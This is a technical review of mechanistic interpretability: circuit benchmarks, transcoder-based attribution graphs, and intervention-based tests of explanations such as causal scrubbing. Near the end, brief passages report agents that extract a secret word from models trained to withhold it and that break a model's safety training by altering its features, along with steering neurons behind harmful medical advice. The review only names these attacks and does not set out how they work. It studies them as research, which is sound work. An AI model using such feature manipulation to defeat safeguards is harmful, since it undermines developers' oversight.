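In most papers before 2025, researchers tested their methods on their own tasks with their own metrics. Mueller and colleagues then built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which provides shared tasks and metrics. Its tasks are the two-names task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark pairs each task only with models that do it reasonably well. It also includes a small transformer that the researchers trained to use a known circuit.

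For a circuit C in a network N, the benchmark computes faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full model gets 1. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that does the task better than the full model therefore improves CPR and worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues built different circuits for the two scores. For CPR they kept the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest scores of either sign. This is how one method can do well on both.

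The table gives CMD followed by CPR for the three pairs on which every method ran.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 | Two names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.28 | 0.49 / 1.19 | 0.56 / 0.92 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 / 2.01 | 0.03 / 1.91 | 0.14 / 1.09 |
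| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.58 | 0.04 / 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.18 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.45 |

Mueller and colleagues ranked the input version of integrated gradients first on average for both scores. The activation version, plain attribution patching and uniform gradient sampling were competitive. Node circuits did badly, probably because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so the circuit quickly reaches the size limit.

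Exact edge patching computes the quantity that the gradient methods approximate, yet on Qwen its CMD was far worse than that of any edge-level gradient method, although its CPR was better than that of plain attribution patching. On the transformer with the known circuit, it ranked edges worse than chance. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor performance. Interactions between edges may explain the rest, since measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing thousands at once. However, uniform gradient sampling takes many edges into account together, and it did not perform best either.

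### Results since the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from attribution patching, both versions of integrated gradients, and a learned mask that started from integrated-gradients scores. Compared with the input version of integrated gradients, this raised CPR on the hidden test set for the two-names task from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen. For multiple choice on Qwen, CPR rose only from 1.16 to 1.19. They did not submit results for the larger models.

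A second team found that some edges get a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. They dropped these edges and changed how they selected from the rest. CPR on Llama's two-names task rose from 2.08 to 2.39, but CMD on Llama's multiple-choice task was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for the input version of integrated gradients. Brunello and colleagues searched for whole routes instead. Their method was among the best on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but reached only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen. They suspect that it found too few routes, because Qwen has many more layers. Arad and colleagues found no method clearly best overall and did not compare how much compute the methods used.

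Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the leaderboard in 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model scores 1, so on average these circuits' margin in favour of the right answer, measured from the ablated baseline, is more than five times the full model's. Their CMD must therefore be at least 4.6, far worse than that of random edges. This makes the circuits a poor description of what the model does, though they may be a good guide to what promotes the right answer.

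Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because it has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They propose another measure, which gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one. On that measure, their standard method was the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of component.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka's released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's twelve model-task pairs, this time using nodes. The sum of 1 − CMD over the pairs was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. Matryoshka still recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits.

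JuntaLearner patches sets of components together. It keeps a score for each component, draws random sets that favour high scores, and raises the scores of components in the sets that do the most damage when patched. The sets start large and shrink during training. A separate test on attention heads used fifteen model-task pairs and measured the damage from removing each circuit, on a scale where 1 means as much damage as patching every head. JuntaLearner's circuits averaged 0.65, and those from exact patching of single heads averaged 0.64. Task-specific tuning raised JuntaLearner's average only to 0.67, so its advantage over patching components one at a time is small, at least for heads. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models but much faster on Llama-3.1 8B, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

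### Predicting a circuit from other circuits

Every method described so far starts from scratch for each model and task. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on circuits from many cases to predict which edges belong to the circuit in a new case. A graph neural network gives each part of a graph a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring parts, which is called message passing. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, represents each edge by its activations on the two prompts and by gradients, then scores how likely the edge is to belong to the circuit.

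Training requires knowing which edges belong to the circuit, and nobody knows this for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues therefore used small transformers that had been trained to follow a known program. They trained on 25 model-task pairs and tested on 16, keeping closely related programs in the same group. Their main measure was the AUROC, roughly the chance that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. Their method's median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 without message passing. They also adapted PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph neural networks, and it reached 0.950 when fitted separately to each case. Integrated gradients did better than both.

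Despite these high figures, a method can rank most edges correctly and still choose many wrong ones, because in the median case only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit. Tan and colleagues limited each method to as many edges as the true circuit has. The median share of correct edges was then 53% for Graph Circuit Learning, 60% for attribution patching and 71% for ACDC. ACDC also had the best average CMD, at 0.043 compared with 0.179 for Graph Circuit Learning. ACDC dates from 2023, but it is still hard to beat on graphs small enough to test every edge. The largest graph in the test set had 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small.

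## Graphs built from learned features, and what they leave out

An edge from an attention head to an MLP block shows that information passes between them, but not what the information is about. Attribution graphs are meant to show both. Their nodes are learned features, such as one that is active on mentions of Texas, and each graph covers a model's choice of one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools, several other groups have since re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

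### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what an activation contains, but the next MLP block applies a non-linear function to every neuron, which makes it hard to trace how one feature affects a later one. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. Like a sparse autoencoder's features, each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines the feature's strength, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits.

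In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, the feature activations a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

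The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shorten the paths in a graph. Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

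### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts about how AI agents use memory.

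Errors in the replacement model compound. Each layer's features learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they receive activations that earlier errors have already distorted. For a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs in three ways:

- it adds back the exact difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, as a fixed vector;
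- it keeps every attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, as it was in the original run;
- it also keeps the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream.

The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This is true however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

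### Why the edges are linear

In an attention head, only the choice of attention weights is non-linear. With the weights frozen, the head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Dividing by a frozen number is linear too, and the features have taken over the MLP blocks' non-linear work. Nothing non-linear is left between one feature's activation and the sum that enters the next feature. The edge from source s to target t is therefore

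edge = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is an effective weight. This weight adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the residual stream has two dimensions. A "Texas" feature is active at "Dallas" with strength 4 and has decoder vector (2, 1). At the last position, one attention head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5 and copies its vector unchanged. The frozen normalisation then divides by 2. A "say Austin" feature at that position has encoder vector (1, 2). The effective weight is (2·1 + 1·2) · 0.5 / 2 = 1, so the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 4 · 1 = 4.

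One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes computing each edge by multiplying the gradient at its source by the vector that the source adds to the residual stream.

### A small graph with numbers

Suppose the whole graph for this prompt has six nodes: the tokens "Dallas" and "capital", the two features, an error node, and the logit for "Austin". The effective weight from "say Austin" to the logit is 1.5, and the graph's edges are as follows.

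| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | "Dallas" +3, error +1 | 4 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" +4, "capital" +2, error −2 | 4 |
| Logit for "Austin" | "say Austin" +6, error +2 | 8 |

The error node holds what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. A real graph has one for each layer and token position. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph accounts for their values. Without the error node in this example, "Texas" would have strength 3, "say Austin" would have 3 + 2 = 5, and the logit would be 7.5 instead of 8.

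To measure a node's influence on the output, researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same target. "Say Austin" supplies 0.75 of the logit's input and the error node 0.25. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and a node's influence is the sum over all paths from it to the logit:

- "Dallas": 0.75 · 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.28
- "capital": 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.19
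- error node: 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.53

The three add up to 1 because every path traced back from the logit ends at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the part that comes from tokens, which is 0.47 here. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, over all nodes with inputs, weighting each node by its influence. In this graph, every such node gets three quarters of its input from tokens and features, so completeness is 0.75. The replacement score is lower because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes all the way back to a token.

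Neither score measures how far off someone would be if they ignored the error nodes. Here the error node has more than half the influence, but removing it only lowers the logit from 8 to 7.5 because its positive and negative effects partly cancel.

### Pruning

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. The usual pruning rule keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence left in the graph. In the small graph, keeping the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% removes only "capital", which has the least influence, even though any sensible explanation of the answer would include it.

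Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. In one graph for completing an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, and the default left 55 nodes with 0.70. These scores count the removed nodes as errors. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play the same role into "supernodes". The acronym graph, for "National Digital Analytics Group", had three features for the word "digital", and they mattered only because the word begins with D.

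### How much passes through error nodes

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores of unpruned graphs over 100 prompts.

| How the CLT limits active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
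| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget per training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One budget per token, shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Between 38% and 42% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes, even though these nodes supply only about a tenth of the input to an important node. The JumpReLU version came second on replacement despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of active features fixed.

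Scores are higher on smaller models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Scores also vary with the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, but it does not establish why.

Averages also hide cases where the method fails completely. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a malware request that was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

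### Whether interventions agree with the graph

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how downstream features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Some of this agreement follows from the method, which froze attention and held the MLP outputs near the ablated feature at precomputed values. Under these conditions, a direct effect almost has to match its edge in the graph. Indirect effects test the graph better, because a change in feature A that alters B may not go on to alter C as the graph predicts.

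A broader test applied the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is a better guide to effects a few layers away than to effects many layers away.

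Experiments on particular mechanisms look more convincing. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, which went from 95 to 98. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to get a clear effect, and they usually reported the layer range where the effect was largest. Both practices make it easier to confirm a hypothesis.

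Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extended the method to image generators. They worked mainly on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps, and gave their transcoders the step number as an extra input. Each graph covers one feature at one layer, position and step, not a whole image. The contributions add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant, and pruning increases the average error in this sum by about four percentage points. This only checks the arithmetic, so they also scaled features up or down during image generation.

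In ten of these experiments, annotators compared the images without knowing which ones had an intervention. One experiment was designed to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen for being active at the same time. A second model gave the same result, and a third gave a weaker one. This is good evidence that the graphs help in choosing interventions, especially since the images passed through 38 further blocks that the graphs leave out. But the cases came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they do not show how often a randomly chosen graph would be right.

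### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention makes the graph "essentially useless". After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and omits how the model worked out that 1945 is correct.

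The missing step has a structure that researchers can use. A head's attention score is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. Each vector is a sum over features, so, leaving aside errors and constants, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the features at the current position, j indexes those at the earlier one, and qᵢⱼ measures how much the pair raises the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by such interactions and add them to attribution graphs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few low-dimensional parts of the query–key space that people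 can interpret.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training GPT-2 until most of its attention weights were zero. On average, 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads then accounted for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, where the causes of attention to a word may differ from those in the original.

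### One graph for one prompt

Effective weights include the prompt's attention pattern, so they change between prompts. Two features have a fixed weight only along the direct path through the residual stream, and many of these fixed weights are interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive ones connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

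They therefore rescale each fixed weight V by how active the source i tends to be when the target j is active:

V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over the data. This makes many more of the connections interpretable, but it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together and their connection gets a score of zero. Graphs for single prompts have a related gap, since by default they contain only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature, and the graph for a question about a famous person does not show the suppressed feature unless someone adds it.

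Features can also be too specific to carry over between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph first explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) describe a substitute that is not faithful. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using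 any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and supplied the second layer's output directly. In the original network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which must reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own features, recovered the second step.

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with a vector of length 1 for each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. Writing to later layers from one early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than using a separate feature for each layer.

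Something similar may happen in language models. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the CLT's graph, this looks like pure memorisation. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs also contribute. Steering against those features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests the features matter in the original model, though Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer transcoders could be adding structure that the model doesn't have.

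A per-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs using features the network doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a network that returns the absolute value of each input number. When one input with three non-zero numbers appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, because training penalizes one active feature less than three. The original network has no such feature. Olah removed it by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah presents this work as preliminary. One drawback of the fix is that if the original network uses superposition, its Jacobian contains interference that a transcoder should not copy.

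### Graphs built on neurons

Some researchers build graphs from the model's own neurons instead of training a substitute. These graphs need error nodes only if they leave out some neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and compared the resulting models with transcoders. Without training, the neurons did worse, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Training one linear map on each layer's pruned output made the neurons better than the transcoders at reproducing the original model's predictions, but they still reconstructed activations less well. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without helping to predict what the model will do.

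Many transcoder features are also close copies of neurons. In late layers, these copies often account for over half of all feature activations. The other features were much less consistent across training runs. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, two runs of a million-feature transcoder shared only about 22,000 features, and about half of those were copies of neurons. The shared total is roughly the number of neurons in that layer, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

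Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. At the usual levels of sparsity, Gemma Scope, a public set of transcoders, got higher replacement scores than neurons did. Transcoders are also better at picking out narrow concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on text containing the phrase, while almost no neurons were. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when the neurons are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents all the extra concepts that transcoders find.

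### Automating the reading of graphs

Both kinds of graph take experts hours to interpret. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work for graphs of neurons. It records which input words contribute to each neuron's activation and which output words the neuron promotes. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. A second model tries to predict the recorded numbers from a description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded numbers.

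On questions like the one about Dallas, the generated descriptions scored an average of 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for outputs, while human labels scored 0.779 and 0.648. The comparison favours the system because it writes several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. A person still has to choose the number of groups. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for the effect of a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice, and steering them changed the behaviour.

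In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues let AI agents answer questions by following edges through a transcoder graph instead of using a written summary. They tested the agents on finding irrelevant features that a classifier relies on, extracting a secret word from models trained not to reveal it, and breaking a model's safety training by changing its features. The agents matched or outperformed specialised methods that do not use the graph. Success at these tasks does not show that the graph describes the computation accurately, since an agent can find a secret word from a graph with several wrong edges.

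## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

A graph can be useful even if some of its edges are wrong, so researchers need a separate way to check whether it describes the network correctly. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, since the two-entry table for the toy network does that without describing how the network computes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations. The table has no intermediate values, so it can only be behaviourally faithful.

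Researchers mostly test explanations by intervening on the network. If an explanation implies that some part doesn't matter, changing that part should not affect the network's behaviour. If it implies that a part records some fact about the input, replacing the part's value with its value on any other input for which that fact is true should not affect the behaviour either.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

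Kevin Wang and colleagues used three criteria for their two-names circuit. Let N be the full network, C a circuit, and F(C) a measure of the behaviour when everything outside C is ablated. N∖K is the network with the parts in K ablated as well. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(N) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(N∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.
- **Minimality:** for every part v in C, there is some set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

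Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. The MIB score from earlier is a rescaled version of it.

In the toy network, let F be the output on input 3, with every ablated edge carrying its value from input 1. The full network gives 17, and ablating every edge gives 6. The circuit of six edges that leaves out the three edges into and out of A2 also gives 17, so it is faithful. It is complete because resampling A2 never changes the output, whatever else is ablated. It is also minimal, because removing any one of its six edges lowers the output by 2 to 8.

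If we care only about whether the output is above 10, a circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. Consider a smaller circuit with four edges: x→A1, A1→B, A1→output and B→output. On input 3 it gives 1 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 13, which is above 10, so it is faithful. Removing any of its edges brings the output down to 10 or less, so it is also minimal. But it isn't complete, because if we remove B→output from both, the circuit gives 10 and the full network gives 12. The full network stays above 10 because it has an edge from x straight to the output, which the circuit leaves out.

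Redundancy is also why minimality refers to a set K. In the six-edge circuit, removing x→output alone leaves the output at 15, which makes the edge look unnecessary, but removing it after B→output lowers the output from 12 to 10.

Checking completeness takes a lot of computation. Wang's circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers try only some of them.

### Causal scrubbing

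All three criteria concern which parts matter. They don't test a claim about what a part computes, such as "this head checks whether the string starts with an opening bracket". Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, designed their method to test both kinds of claim. A hypothesis in their sense consists of:

- a graph G that gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset;
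- an interpretation I, which is a second graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand;
- a map from each node of I to its own node in G, such that every edge in I has a counterpart in G.

The map matches nodes of I with nodes of G but doesn't define how to translate a feature into an activation. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant.

The algorithm then makes every swap that the hypothesis allows:

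1. Pick a reference input and start at the output node.
2. For each node feeding into it that has a counterpart in I, pick a random input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference. Compute the node's activation by repeating the procedure from there, with the new input as the reference.
3. For the nodes feeding into it that have no counterpart, pick one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on that.
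4. Run the node on the activations collected.

Repeating this for many reference inputs gives an average loss. The procedure is equivalent to running the tree of separate paths with different inputs at its leaves. Chan and colleagues prove that these inputs are as random as possible while preserving the usual joint distribution of the values entering each node of the interpretation. The unimportant nodes in step 3 share one random input so that the result does not depend on whether the graph shows a layer's heads as one node or several.

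The score is the share of loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. The score can be negative or above 100%, so Chan and colleagues use it to help compare losses and warn against reading it as a real fraction.

### A scrub by hand

For example, suppose the toy network's input x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the outputs are 6, 11, 17 and 23 respectively. The task is to decide whether x is large, meaning at least 3. The network classifies x as large if its output is above 14, which is always correct. A researcher proposes that A1 and B each record whether x is large, that the output depends only on A1 and B, and that B depends only on A1.

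The structure of this hypothesis implies that the edges from x and A2 to both B and the output can carry values swapped in from any input. Because of the meaning the researcher gave to A1 and B, their values on input 3 can also replace their values on input 4, and the same goes for inputs 1 and 2.

Here is one run with reference input 3:

- For A1→output, we need a large input and draw 4, so the edge carries 8.
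- For B→output, we need a large input and draw 3. To compute B we repeat the procedure. A1→B needs a large input, and we draw 4, so it carries 8. For x and A2 we can use any input and draw 1, so they carry 1 and 3. B receives 12 and returns 5.
- For x and A2 at the output, we can use any input and draw 2, so they carry 2 and 3.

The total is 8 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 18, which is above 14, so the answer is still right. Over all possible draws, the scrubbed network is wrong one time in 32. With shuffled labels it would be wrong half the time, so the hypothesis recovers about 94% of the loss.

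If the researcher instead claimed that A1 and B record whether x is odd, and kept the same structure, the score would be exactly zero. Inputs 1 and 3 would be interchangeable under this claim, even though 1 is small and 3 is large, and so would inputs 2 and 4.

If we allow only the structural swaps, so that A1 always has its true value, the error rises to one in 16 and the score falls to 87.5%, even though this tests a weaker claim. On reference input 3, A1 now sends its lower "large" value, 6, both to B and to the output, and the errors on large inputs occur only when both values are 6. The meaning swaps draw the two values separately, which breaks this real correlation and raises the score because both values are 6 less often.

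### Scores on real networks

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model is right on 99.99% of random strings. They proposed that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never drops below zero. This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. Adding that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis raised the figure to 93%. It fell to 72% when they added claims about how the heads get this information, which they took as a sign that important parts of the behaviour were still unexplained.

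A high score therefore means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. In a second experiment, on induction in a two-layer model, one hypothesis scored 76%. Letting four first-layer heads run normally raised the score to 91% but made the hypothesis less specific about what those heads do. A more specific version, in which three of the heads act as if they attended only to the current token, scored 86%.

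Making an explanation more specific can also raise its score, as in the toy network. In the parenthesis model, specifying the inputs to the third head at each position raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%.

### Causal abstraction

Unlike causal scrubbing, the method in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) runs the interpretation as a separate program to check whether it reacts to changes as the network does. It treats the network as a low-level causal model L and the proposed algorithm as a high-level one, H. An alignment gives each variable in H its own set of activations in L, and a map τ that turns the values of those activations into a value of the variable. Activations not assigned to any variable are ignored.

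H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

where ω(i) is the same intervention translated into H's variables. It makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then map the result, or map the intervention and then carry it out on the algorithm.

Go back to the toy network with inputs 1 and 3. Two algorithms both begin by computing D = 2x, which corresponds to A1, and then compute the output Z:

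- Algorithm P: Z = x + D + 3 + max(0, x + D − 4)
- Algorithm Q: Z = 1.5D + 3 + max(0, 1.5D − 4)

Algorithms P and Q both give 6 on input 1 and 17 on input 3. They differ in whether x affects the output only through D. To find out which one describes the network correctly, we run an interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. We run each on a base input, but replace one variable's value with the value it takes on a source input. With base 3 and source 1, A1 becomes 2 and the network gives 9. P also gives 9, but Q gives 6. With base 1 and source 3, the network and P give 13, and Q gives 17.

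Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the two outputs agree:

IIA = E over i of 1[output of τ(L after i) = output of H after ω(i)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. There are four pairs of base and source here. P agrees with the network on all four, so its IIA is 100%. Q agrees only on the two pairs whose base and source are the same, so its IIA is 50%. If we used only pairs of that kind, IIA would be the ordinary accuracy of the algorithm's outputs, and Q would get full marks.

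Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several into one, and merging several values of one variable. In the toy network, examples of these are ignoring A2, treating A1 and A2 as one node, and recording only whether B's result is above 4. A variable can also be spread across many neurons, so they translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back.

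Researchers still have to choose which alignments to test. The Stanford AI Lab points out that they may miss real causal structure if they test the wrong ones.

### What each method accepts

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023) compared causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and a third method, and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. The table shows some differences between the first two and adds full causal abstraction, which also compares the intermediate variables.

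| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node just stores all its inputs | Accepts | Reject | Rejects |
| Includes an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Can accept | Can accept | Rejects |
| Wrong on single inputs, but the errors cancel on average | Accepts | Reject | Rejects |
| Fails only when the network mixes more inputs than its ordinary graph allows | Rejects | Can accept | Can accept |

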